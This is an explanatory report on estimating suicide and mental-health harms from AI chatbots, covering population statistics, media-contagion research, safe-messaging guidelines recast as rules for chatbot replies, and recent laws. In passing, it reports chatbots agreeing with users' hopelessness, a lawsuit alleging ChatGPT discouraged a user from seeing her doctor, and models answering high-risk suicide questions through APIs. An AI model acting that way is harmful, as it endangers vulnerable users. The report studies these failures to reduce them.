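All of these records begin with people who came to harm. A survey of the general population also includes people who use chatbots without trouble and people who don't use them, so it can compare the groups. One survey of 20,847 US adults found that the odds of depressive symptoms were 1.29 times as high among daily AI users as among other people. If 20 in 100 other people had symptoms, about 24 in 100 daily users would have them.

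The survey cannot say which came first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has no effect on anyone's mood, but that 12.5% of people with depressive symptoms use it daily, compared with 10% of people without. Among 1,000 people with symptoms there would be 125 daily users, and among 4,000 people without symptoms there would be 400. The odds ratio is then

(125 ÷ 400) ÷ (875 ÷ 3,600) = 1.29,

exactly what the survey found. A small tendency for depressed people to use AI more would explain the whole result. So would something that leads to both, such as loneliness or losing a job. The survey supports a claim of association and leaves causation and selection equally possible.

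Researchers can do better by following people over time. In an emulated trial, they use ordinary survey data to imitate a randomised trial. They choose a starting point, compare people who use AI with people who don't but were otherwise similar at the start, and measure both groups again later. One such study followed up 3,109 people and found no effect on depressive symptoms (mean difference −0.18 points on the symptom scale, 95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59).

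Both results can be right if depressed people are more likely to use AI and AI does little to the average person's mood. Because of that selection, a survey at one moment would find a link, while a study that starts with similar people would not. The emulated trial is the best evidence here on causation, but it depends on having measured everything important at the start. If people tend to take up a chatbot when they feel at their worst, many of them would have improved anyway, and that recovery could hide some harm.

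The study was also too small to detect a modest average effect. Judging by the width of the interval, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI changed the average score by about 1.1 points or more.

For example, if AI raised the score by five points in one user out of ten and did nothing to the rest, the average would rise by 0.5 points, still inside the interval. Benefits to other users could cancel out even that rise. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a chatbot built for therapy than those on a waiting list did.

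Depressive symptoms are the wrong measure for much of the harm in the lawsuits and chat logs. Someone who wrongly believes they have made a great scientific discovery may feel wonderful for weeks and report few symptoms on a depression questionnaire. Follow-up surveys can also miss people in severe crisis, because they may not respond.

A study of this size would miss rare harms, just as a persuasion experiment would miss rare compliance with a dangerous request. If chatbots caused a severe crisis in one out of 10,000 users each year, we would expect 0.3 cases a year among 3,109 users and 90,000 among 900 million.

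## Estimating the harm from one system, and whether statistics would show it

Multiplying a small risk by a large audience is the start of any estimate of a system's total harm. The full formula has one more term:

extra harms = readers exposed × baseline rate over the period × (rate ratio − 1).

The first two terms give the number of harms that would have happened anyway, and the last converts that number into the change caused by the text. If the ratio is below 1, the result is negative, meaning the text prevented harm.

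Researchers know more about these terms for suicide than for any other harm. Anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

### A news story

Suppose that the American media report a celebrity's death by suicide. About 340 million people live in the United States. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, count 48,824 deaths by suicide in 2024 and, provisionally, 48,789 in 2025. That is roughly 49,000 a year, or 4,100 a month, or 12 a month for every million people. With the rate ratio of 1.13 from the BMJ meta-analysis, the extra deaths in the following month are

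340 million × 12 per million × 0.13 ≈ 530.

Nobody knows how many people saw the news, but the estimate doesn't depend on that number. The studies compared deaths in whole populations, including people who never saw the story, so the "readers" in the formula must be the whole population. If only half the country saw the story and it affected nobody else, the rate ratio among those who saw it was 1.26, and the estimate is still 530 because half as many people had twice the effect. The estimate would be wrong only if it applied the population's ratio to the readers alone, or the readers' ratio to everybody.

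The baseline is well known, but it has to cover the same period as the ratio. Applying the 13% to a whole year's deaths would give more than 6,000 extra deaths, but the studies followed the population for two months at most.

Most of the uncertainty is in the rate ratio. Its confidence interval of 1.08 to 1.18 gives 330 to 740 deaths. The next case could easily fall outside that range, since Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the variation between studies to real differences. A rise of 5 to 8%, which is probably more typical, gives 205 to 330 deaths. The older estimate of 2.6 extra deaths per million people gives about 880 (range 310 to 1,460). A few hundred deaths seems a reasonable estimate for most celebrities, with more for the most famous.

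### A chatbot

For a chatbot, all three terms are uncertain. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *AI in Psychotherapy* applies that share to roughly 900 million weekly users and gets 1.3 million people a week. The total over a year could be from 1.3 million, if the same people return every week, to about 70 million, if they are different people each week.

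These people are at higher risk than the average newspaper reader, but most of them will survive. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a survey in which 9.4 million American adults had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. Even if all 49,000 people who died by suicide that year had been among them, only about 0.5% of the group would have died.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people at raised risk use one chatbot during a year. The table shows how many deaths the chatbot would add or prevent at three baseline rates:

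| Rate ratio | Baseline 0.1% (1,000 deaths) | Baseline 0.3% (3,000 deaths) | Baseline 0.5% (5,000 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 fewer | 300 fewer | 500 fewer |
| 0.99 | 10 fewer | 30 fewer | 50 fewer |
| 1.00 | no change | no change | no change |
| 1.01 | 10 more | 30 more | 50 more |
| 1.13 | 130 more | 390 more | 650 more |

Nobody knows which row is right, or even whether the true ratio is above or below 1. Ratios below 1 are plausible because some people say chatbots have helped them through a crisis. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports on patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic. Of the 100 who answered an open question about their chatbot use, 17 described turning to one in situations such as acute distress or suicidal thoughts. The survey and the chat logs in the previous section have opposite biases, because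 the survey could only include people who survived, and the logs came only from people who said they had been harmed.

A single ratio can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose the chatbot lowers the risk by 5% for people who would account for 2,400 of 3,000 expected deaths, and raises it by 20% for those who would account for the other 600. It prevents 120 deaths and causes 120, so the formula gives zero. A developer who could identify the second group would still have 120 added deaths to prevent.

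### How far the news figure carries over

Researchers measured the 1.13 figure for news stories, and it may not apply to chatbots. It doesn't carry over reliably even between countries, since Pitman and colleagues found no clear rise in England and Wales after Robin Williams died. Chats also differ from news stories in several ways, some of which would raise the figure and some of which would lower it.

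Some of a news story's effect may come from many people seeing it at once. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest, for example, that heavy coverage can make suicide seem a more acceptable way to deal with difficulties. A private chat usually involves no celebrity to identify with and no public attention, which should make imitation weaker. But it also has no friend or editor who can see a harmful reply and object to it.

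A chatbot also tailors its text to one person and responds to what that person writes, which probably makes its effect larger, whether helpful or harmful. Unlike a newspaper, it can ask how somebody is feeling and remind them of a sister they mentioned last week. It can also supply arguments that fit that person's own reasons for feeling hopeless.

According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, the risk from chatbot use develops over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. Repeated use increases the harm when conversations are going badly, because the exposure continues long after a news story would have faded. It also gives the chatbot more chances to direct the person to help when conversations are going well.

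Finally, one model's habits recur in all its conversations. If each of a hundred newspapers has a 1% chance of adopting some harmful habit, one of them will have it on average. A single chatbot with the same 1% chance and the same total readership would do as much harm on average, but it would usually do none and occasionally expose every reader. Roytburg (2025) reports in *I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, loses sleep over small decisions about a model's behaviour that probably affect hundreds of millions of people. A correction to the model can reach those people as quickly as a harmful habit can.

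The same model can behave differently depending on how people reach it. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, through the public websites and again through the APIs that other companies use to build their own products. Clinicians had rated some of the questions as very risky to answer. The chatbots answered those questions directly 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% through the APIs. A rate ratio for ChatGPT's own website might therefore be wrong for a video game built on the same model.

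Taken together, these differences make 1.13 no more than one value to try in the formula for a chatbot.

### What people would have done otherwise

A rate ratio compares two situations, such as a month with a news story and the same month without it. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a friend, a therapist, a search engine or nothing. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues for measuring a chatbot's effect on society against what its users would otherwise have done. The choice of comparison can change the direction of the effect as well as its size.

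In a loneliness experiment that Tappin cites as an example, participants spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Those who talked to GPT-3 or a stranger became less lonely by about the same amount, and the other two groups did not. The chatbot's estimated effect therefore depends on whether it is compared with YouTube or with a stranger. The experiment did not include time with friends or family, which might have helped more.

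Most users seem to have someone other than a chatbot to talk to. In Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, 53% of respondents said that without a chatbot they would have friends and family to talk to, 22% routinely saw a professional, and 17.5% had nobody. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, 13.1% of 1,805 American adults said they would turn to no one with a mental health concern. But people who have friends won't necessarily call them late at night, so the share who would otherwise talk to nobody is probably higher than these figures suggest.

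Whether a chatbot does more good than harm can depend on what its users would otherwise do. In the example with 3,000 expected deaths, the rate ratio might be 0.90 for people who would otherwise be alone and 1.05 for people who would otherwise talk to a friend. If the people who would be alone account for 20% of the expected deaths, the chatbot prevents 60 deaths among them and adds 120 among the rest, a net increase of 60. If they account for 40%, it prevents 120 and adds 90, a net decrease of 30.

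Researchers can learn about these alternatives when a chatbot is withdrawn. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* describes a survey of where people had turned for support since Ash became unavailable in the UK. The answer options included doctors, friends, other AI tools and not seeking support.

The right comparison also depends on the decision. A government considering a ban needs to know what users would do without the chatbot, while a company choosing between two versions needs to compare them. Tappin points out that the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation that leads people to harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made, but does not define "otherwise".

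### A base rate mistaken for an effect

One widely repeated figure involves no comparison. In September 2025 Altman said that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week, and that if 10% of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 ChatGPT users die by suicide each week. Roytburg presents the 1,500 as people who may have talked to ChatGPT and died anyway. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* describes them as people who may be talking to ChatGPT about suicide before they die.

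Altman's calculation multiplies the number of readers by a baseline suicide rate, which gives only the first two terms of the formula. It assumes that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, and it uses no information about what anyone said to ChatGPT. If one person in ten had a library card, the same calculation would give 1,500 suicides a week among library members.

To estimate an effect, we also need the rate ratio. If it were exactly 1, ChatGPT would add no deaths, although 1,500 of its users would still die each week. At 1.01, it would add about 15 deaths a week, and at 0.99 it would prevent about 15.

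Altman worried that ChatGPT had missed chances to help, which is a reasonable concern even if it caused none of the deaths. But we can't tell from the 1,500 figure how many chances there were. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a review in which about half of people who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intent in the preceding week or month, so many of the 1,500 may never have mentioned such intent to a chatbot.

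### Whether death statistics would show the harm

If deaths occur independently, a monthly count typically varies by about the square root of its average. For 4,100 deaths, that is about 64. The 530 extra deaths after a celebrity's suicide are about eight times as large, so they stand out. A 1% rise is 41 deaths, which is too few to distinguish from random variation.

A 1% rise is 490 deaths over a year. Random variation in one year's count is about 221 deaths (the square root of 49,000). Because both years vary, the difference between them typically varies by about 313 (221 × √2). The rise is only 1.6 times that, so it could easily be chance.

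Real death counts also change for many other reasons. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *US suicide rate declines 2%*, deaths by suicide fell from 49,316 in 2023 to 48,824 in 2024, a drop of 492, which is almost exactly the size of a 1% effect. In HealthDay's *Suicide deaths fell slightly in 2024, CDC reports* (2025), Katherine Keyes, who co-wrote Fink's study of deaths after Robin Williams died, said it was unclear whether the fall was a blip. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* suggests that the 988 number, wider benefits and distance from the pandemic may have contributed to the decline since 2022.

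Longer trends in suicide and suicide attempts, whether rising or falling, could also hide a small effect of chatbots. University of Utah Health's *Landmark study reveals century long cycles* (2026) describes decades-long rises and falls in American suicide rates, and a steady increase in risk among young people over more than half a century. Trends can also differ by age. CDC's *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* reports that between 2021 and 2025, the share of emergency visits that were for suspected suicide attempts fell by 20.8% among 12- to 17-year-olds but rose among adults aged 26 and over. Final death figures typically come out 11 months after the end of the year, by which time a developer may have replaced the model.

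Even a large change in suicide deaths can be hard to explain. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* reports that from July 2022 to the end of 2024, deaths by suicide among people aged 15 to 34 were 11%, or more than 4,300, below the expected number. They fell by 18% in the ten states where use of the hotline grew most and by about 11% in the ten where it grew least, which suggests that the hotline helped. But ChatGPT came out four months after the 988 number, so someone could cite the same national figures to argue that chatbots save lives. If chatbots had instead raised deaths in this age group by 3%, the fall would have been about 14% without them, and nobody could detect that increase from the totals.

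Researchers can detect the effect of a celebrity's death because it happens on a known date and the extra deaths follow within days. People took up chatbots gradually, so the closest equivalent is a major model update, which changes many conversations on one day.

A developer could learn more by linking its own records to death records, with strict privacy protections, and comparing users who received different versions, but it would still need enormous numbers of users. If it divided the million people at raised risk equally between two versions, and one version increased the risk by 5%, it would expect 1,500 deaths in one group and 1,575 in the other. That is a difference of 75, with random variation of about 55. The comparison would usually miss this effect but would probably detect a 13% rise. Suicide attempts are more common than deaths, so the developer could detect a problem sooner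 by tracking them. Average symptoms, the outcome in Perlis, Gunning and colleagues' *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), are less informative.

The lack of an obvious rise in national deaths is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are safe. It makes a sudden 10% increase unlikely, but a system could add several hundred deaths a year in the United States and no one could show it from the totals.

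### What a catastrophe would take

A text-only system could do harm on a much larger scale through small effects on many readers, through a few readers with great power, or through one reader who gains rare know-how. The evidence is best for small effects on many readers. Altman's 1,500 deaths a week come to 78,000 a year. If ChatGPT had a rate ratio of 1.01, it would add 780 deaths a year worldwide. The news figure of 1.13, if it held all year, would add about 10,000. Adding a million deaths a year would take a rate ratio of about 14, far above any researchers have measured for news in a whole population.

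The formula assumes that each reader's act does separate harm, but some harms occur only when enough people act. A bank can probably pay a thousand people who withdraw their savings because of a false forecast, but if a million do so, it may fail, and people who never read the forecast may suffer too. None of the studies of news, persuasion or chatbot users measured this kind of effect.

Rare know-how needs a different calculation, because one act could kill a huge number of people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 of 900 million users, or one in ten million, want to cause mass deaths. If a system's text raises each one's yearly chance of succeeding from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it adds 0.009 attacks a year, or about one every 110 years. If an attack killed a million people, the average would be 9,000 extra deaths a year, more than ten times the 780 above, but none would appear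 in death statistics until an attack happened.

The laboratory trials with beginners, which mostly tested models from 2025, give some evidence about how much AI text improves a person's ability. They don't show how many readers want to cause mass deaths or how many people an attack would kill. A hundredfold error in either number would make the estimate wrong by the same factor.

There is hardly any evidence about readers with great power. A finance minister or military commander who follows bad advice could do more harm than a million ordinary readers, but there is no useful baseline rate for a decision that one person makes once. The experiments on advice and persuasion show that ordinary people often follow a mistaken or biased system, but average effects on thousands of volunteers are a poor guide to how one official will act. An official may be harder to mislead because advisers and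 political rivals can object, or may be too rushed to consult them. Investigators would learn more by examining particular decisions, including what the system wrote, who else checked it, and what the official had planned to do before reading it.

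## Turning safe-messaging guidelines into rules for AI output

If death statistics would miss most of the harm a chatbot might do, its developer needs criteria for judging the text itself. The best-tested criteria are safe-messaging guidelines, which tell journalists how to cover suicide without prompting imitation. Researchers have spent decades checking whether journalists follow them and whether deaths fall.

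Anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

### Vienna in 1987

Suicides on Vienna's underground rose sharply between 1984 and the middle of 1987. A working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention then wrote guidelines for the press and discussed them with newspapers. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) reports that the number fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years. *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck), which also counts attempts, reports a fall of more than 80%. These percentages are based on small numbers. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* (Belur, Sherry and colleagues, 2024) gives 19 cases in the first half of 1987 and 3 in the second.

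If each of those 22 cases had been equally likely to happen in either half, the chance of three or fewer in the second half would be about 1 in 2,300. That figure overstates the evidence for the guidelines because it treats 1987 as an ordinary year. The working group stepped in after a steep rise, and an unusually high count tends to fall on its own. The five years of low counts that followed are harder to explain this way, but there was no comparison city, so something else in Vienna may also have changed. Belur and colleagues note that the research found no significant link between clusters of cases and press reports, and did not confirm that the guidelines caused the fall. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, a review, found no other study of reporting guidance at a single site.

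According to Sonneck and colleagues, the Vienna discussions ended with an agreement to stop reporting cases of suicide, so the study's result is evidence for less coverage at least as much as for better wording. A chatbot's closest equivalent would be to refuse to discuss suicide with someone who has just brought it up. In the Institute of Medicine's *Suicide Contagion* (2001), the researcher Madelyn Gould argued against silence even for newspapers, because silence can foster shame and keep people from seeking help.

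### The current guidelines and the evidence for each rule

The international guidelines date from 2000, and the World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023) is their fourth version. It has 14 recommendations, one of which is about journalists' own wellbeing. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of the other 13. The last column below gives its estimate of how the share of articles following each rule changed after guidelines came out. A ratio of 1.33 could mean a rise from 60% of articles to 80%.

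| Rule | Evidence that the rule matters | Change in compliance (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Do not describe the method | Deaths by the reported method rise more than deaths overall | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) |
| Do not name the place | Deaths have followed reports about well-known places | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.38) |
| Do not make it the top story or keep repeating it | Early deaths in American youth clusters were often linked to front-page stories | 0.98 (0.78 to 1.12) |
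| Take particular care with celebrities | Many studies of national death rates | 1.79 (0.82 to 3.91) |
| Do not romanticise suicide or present it as a solution | The largest rises tend to follow glamorised coverage of entertainers | 1.12 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| Do not reduce it to a single cause | Mostly reasoning: readers with the same trouble may identify with the person who died | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) |
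| Give accurate facts | Deaths rose in Australia after repetitive stories that reinforced myths and reported methods | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) |
| Tell stories of coping | Randomised trials that measured suicidal thoughts | 2.04 (0.83 to 5.03) |
| Say where to find help | Hard to separate from the story around it | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) |

Under the remaining rules, journalists should be careful when interviewing bereaved people, keep headlines calm, avoid pictures and links, and not report the details of a suicide note.

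The features of a story usually occur together, so it is difficult to test one rule at a time. In *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues coded 497 media items for features such as prominence and method, and compared them with later suicides. But a front-page story about a celebrity is also likely to be long, illustrated and detailed.

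Helpful text has the same problem. The American rapper Logic released a song about getting through a suicidal crisis, with the national lifeline's phone number as its title. In the 34 days when the song got the most attention, calls to the lifeline were 6.9% higher than expected and deaths by suicide were 5.5% lower, or 245 fewer. These figures don't show whether the phone number or the story did more good.

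The World Health Organization also warns against articles that set myths beside facts, because readers tend to remember the myths. Its own booklet ends with a list of myths and facts, so even specialists find some of the rules hard to follow.

### Whether the guidelines reduce deaths

Scotti Requena and colleagues found 15 studies from 11 countries. Compliance clearly improved on three of the 13 rules: giving accurate facts, leaving out the method and not reducing a death to one cause. Only three studies measured deaths, and their combined rate ratio was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.11). The researchers conclude that guidelines are unlikely to do harm, which is plausible, but the interval includes both an 11% rise in deaths and a 16% fall.

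Austria had the largest fall of the three. One analysis of its national figures estimated 81 fewer suicides a year after 1987 (95% confidence interval 13 to 149), mainly in the regions where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. This regional pattern is probably the best evidence against other explanations, such as better treatment or a stronger economy, whose effects wouldn't obviously follow newspaper circulation. Even if the estimate is right, the effect was modest, at about 4% of the roughly 2,000 suicides Austria had each year in the 1980s.

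All the evidence comes from comparing one period with another, sometimes with 17 or 18 years in each. The field is also small. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and Jane Pirkis, who each led work on a version of the international guidelines, co-wrote the meta-analysis and some of the studies in it. This doesn't make the results wrong, but an evaluation by outsiders would be useful.

Journalists follow the guidelines inconsistently. *Applying language models for suicide prevention* (Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 200 articles in Israel's two biggest newspapers, which followed the recommended practices about 49% of the time. In Santa Clara County, California, only 17% of 246 media reports on youth suicides included any prevention resource. If guidelines change so little of what newspapers print, we should expect a small effect on deaths even if every rule is right. A chatbot's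 developer can apply a rule to every conversation at once, without persuading thousands of editors.

### From a guideline to a score

"Do not sensationalise" isn't yet something a filter can check. Sorensen, Lien and colleagues (2022), in *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)*, turned the American version of the guidelines into a rating scale with ten criteria. An article gets 2 points on a criterion for full adherence, 1 for partial and 0 for none, with a written definition for each level. The total is

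score = points earned ÷ (20 − 2 × number of criteria that do not apply),

expressed as a percentage.

They tried it on 220 American articles from June 2018, when two celebrities died by suicide three days apart. One researcher rated every article, and one of five others gave each a second rating. The average score was 75%. Articles published on the day of the first death averaged 62%, and those published on the day of the second averaged 80%. Many outlets had faced public criticism in between, which may explain the improvement, but the comparison rests on only 25 articles.

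The two raters gave the same score 81% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which in its simplest form is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. TEMPOS uses a weighted version, in which a one-point disagreement lowers the score less than a two-point one. The average was 0.62, but agreement varied greatly between criteria.

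The following invented news item shows how the scoring works:

> *Shock as goalkeeper reveals suicidal crisis.* Dan Marsh, 31, said he began having suicidal thoughts after losing his place in the team. He told a teammate, who went with him to see a doctor. He is back in training and says he is glad he spoke up.

The scores are one reasonable reading of the criteria:

| Criterion | Raters' kappa | Score | Reason |
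|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of suicide | 0.51 | 2 | The crisis passed with help |
| Factual, non-speculative information | 0.45 | 2 | It is his own account |
| Non-stigmatising language | 0.59 | 2 | The wording is neutral |
| Details of method or scene | 0.94 | 2 | There are none |
| Details of a suicide note | 0.98 | n/a | Nobody died |
| Visual content | 0.83 | n/a | There are no pictures |
| Reasons and risk factors | 0.57 | 1 | It mentions only one trigger |
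| Sensational language | 0.38 | 1 | "Shock" appears in the headline |
| Glamorisation | 0.17 | 2 | There is none |
| Prevention resources | 0.74 | 1 | He got help, but readers don't learn where to find it |

The item scores 13 out of 16, or 81%. Another rater might give the headline 0, which would lower the score to 75%.

Raters agree most on whether an article contains something concrete, such as a method or a phone number, and least on its tone. The very low kappa for glamorisation is partly due to how kappa is calculated. If two raters gave full marks to 85% of articles at random, they would agree at least 72% of the time (0.85²), which leaves little room to do better than chance. Still, because nearly every article passes this criterion, the ratings are little evidence of whether raters would recognise a failure.

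The equal weights are a bigger problem for a filter. Suppose an editor removes "shock" from the headline and adds a helpline number but also a detailed description of a method. The item still scores 13 out of 16. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria probably matter more than others and suggest weighting them. For AI output, it would be safer to block any method detail outright and use the score only for everything else.

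### Language models as raters

People cannot rate every reply from a popular chatbot, so a language model would have to rate most of them. Elyoseph and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude Opus and two psychology students answer yes-or-no questions, based on the international guidelines, about 40 Hebrew news articles. They measured agreement on the total score with an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect. The students' agreement with each other was 0.92. GPT-4's agreement with the two students was 0.81 and 0.87, and Claude's was 0.73 and 0.78. Agreement was lowest between the two models, at 0.68.

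The paper is unclear about whether Claude was too strict or too lenient. According to its summary, Claude underestimated compliance, which would make it too strict. But the models were instructed to give a point for each fault, such as mentioning suicide in the headline, and Claude's average was 6.4, compared with about 7.2 for the students. On that scoring, Claude found too few faults, which would make it too lenient. A developer would need to know which it was, because a filter that is too lenient lets harmful text through, while one that is too strict blocks useful text.

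Levi-Belz and Elyoseph (2026), in *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage*, compared their system's ratings with those of experts on 120 articles in English, Hebrew and French, and found agreement of 0.77. The system also rewrote the articles, raising average compliance from about 45% to about 85%, and a new set of human raters confirmed the improvement. This suggests that a model can probably both grade and repair a draft, at least when the aim is to satisfy a checklist. They did not measure whether the rewritten articles were safer for readers.

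These correlations compare total scores, and two raters can each count seven faults in an article without identifying the same seven. A filter has to identify the specific faults, especially if any one is serious enough to block a reply. The models in the 2025 study are also old now, and current ones would probably do better.

### Rules for a private conversation

Mestas and Arendt (2024), in *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism*, group the rules for journalists into four kinds, covering details of the method, details of the place, anything that makes readers identify with the person who died, and prominence. All except the rules on prominence apply to a chat much as they do to a newspaper. A chatbot should not describe methods or places, should not present a death as romantic or as an escape, and should tell people where to find help. The World Health Organization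 recommends listing only a few services, because a long list can overwhelm people, and checking their details regularly. A chatbot also has to give a number that works in the user's country.

The risk that a reader will identify with someone who died by suicide needs more care in a chat than in a newspaper. Gould described a Japanese study in which suicides rose after stories about Japanese people but not after stories about foreigners. Journalists can't tell which readers resemble the person in a story, but a chat often includes the user's age, work and troubles. A chatbot should not point out what the user has in common with someone who died by suicide. Comparing the user with someone who recovered is probably much safer.

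The rules on prominence and headlines need changing because a private reply has no front page. The prominence rule should instead cover whether a chatbot raises suicide unprompted and how often it returns to the subject. Many chat applications list conversations by title, so a user would see a title that mentions suicide every time they opened the application. A chatbot with a memory might also bring up a user's crisis from last month when they ask for a recipe. It should leave the crisis out of titles and unrelated chats, but still remember it if the user comes back in distress.

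Journalists should usually keep the word "suicide" out of headlines, but a chatbot should not avoid it in conversation. According to the World Health Organization, it is a myth that talking about suicide encourages it. A chatbot that changes the subject may make someone feel they have said something shameful.

A conversation also needs rules that journalism lacks, because the reader writes half of it.

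**Do not agree with hopelessness.** Gould's list of harmful features in news coverage includes treating suicide as unavoidable. A journalist would have to introduce that idea, but in a chat the user often supplies it and the system only has to agree. In Moore and colleagues' logs, the chatbots agreed with most of what users wrote. If someone writes that nothing will ever improve, a reply that calls this realistic breaks the rule even if it doesn't mention suicide. Cheerfully contradicting the person may not help either. The chatbot can acknowledge how bad things feel without accepting the prediction.

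**A chatbot should not discourage users from contacting other people.** The parents in the epilepsy lawsuit accuse ChatGPT of discouraging their daughter from contacting her doctor. The rule needs an exception for users whose partner or parent is abusive. The chatbot should help these users think of someone safer to talk to.

**Do not end with a bare hotline number.** An article prints a number for any reader who might need it, but in a chat one person has just disclosed something painful, and a number alone can seem like a way of ending the conversation. The AI should respond to what the person wrote, ask whether they are safe now, and offer the number along with help deciding whom to contact.

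These rules come from clinical practice and from conversations that went wrong. No study has linked them to deaths, as studies have for some of the rules on news reporting, but researchers have begun to turn clinical judgement into scores. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and Paeth (2025) had 43 practising and trainee therapists rate an open-source model's replies over several turns, using a codebook that clinicians had written and validated. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) tested whether three models could distinguish appropriate from inappropriate replies in an existing inventory. Judging by TEMPOS, raters will easily agree on whether a reply contains a phone number but will find it much harder to agree on whether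 it endorses hopelessness.

### Rules for the other routes

The closest equivalent to the suicide guidelines is for mass violence. The World Health Organization refers journalists to recommendations by the American charity Suicide Awareness Voices of Education, which include paying less attention to the attacker so that others are less likely to identify with them. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, went further in 2019 and refused to say the name of the man who had attacked two mosques in Christchurch. Researchers still disagree about whether coverage leads to more attacks, so the evidence is much weaker than for suicide. But the rule restricts a chatbot very little. It can describe an attack and its victims without volunteering the attacker's name or dwelling on his life, and still give the name to a student who asks for it.

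Some guidance also covers relay, in which readers pass content on to others. The World Health Organization discourages people from sharing stories of suicide and points young people to #chatsafe, a set of Australian guidelines for discussing suicide online.

The rules on advice that people follow on trust mostly govern who may give it. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* describes a California law, AB 489, that forbids developers to state or imply that a licensed health professional is behind an AI system's output. This ban may make users more cautious, but it doesn't make the advice correct. Developers commonly forbid instructions for serious weapons, which covers the most dangerous know-how. No equivalent of the suicide guidelines exists for requests that split a harmful job into innocent-looking tasks, or for forecasts that come true because readers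 believe them, so a filter for either would have to start with untested criteria.

### What the law requires

California's *SB 243* (2025) bars companies from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless it has "a protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish the protocol's details. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the company must make clear that it isn't. According to the state's summary, people injured because a company broke the law can sue, and from July 2027 companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports will include the number of crisis referrals, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

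The law leaves companies to decide what a good reply contains. A hotline number alone seems to meet the referral requirement. Taken literally, a ban on suicide "content" could cover stories of recovery, which are among the few kinds of text with evidence of benefit from randomised trials. The referral count will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in crisis, if detection improved, or if the chatbot gave the number to anyone who sounded sad.

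New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, has similar core requirements. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. During long conversations, they must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The reminder is one of the few legal rules aimed at attachment that builds over time, although many people grow attached to chatbots while knowing what they are.

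Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. The ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended to distort behaviour, but the system must still have used a prohibited technique. A court might decide that constant flattery is such a technique. The Act almost certainly doesn't prohibit an accurate, honest account of a death that includes the method, although such an account breaks the best-supported rule in the guidelines.

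## Filtering messages and whole conversations

People cannot check every reply against such rules, so developers rely on a series of filters, each of which screens a different part of the conversation. Researchers have tested how well some of these filters handle conversations about suicide and delusions. Anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

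### The pipeline

The first filter is the model's own training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that since early 2023 the company has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with support instead. The model has the whole conversation, so it can in principle recognise that an ordinary question means something different from a person who was in despair an hour earlier. But the training can become less reliable as a conversation grows. OpenAI gives the example that ChatGPT may suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

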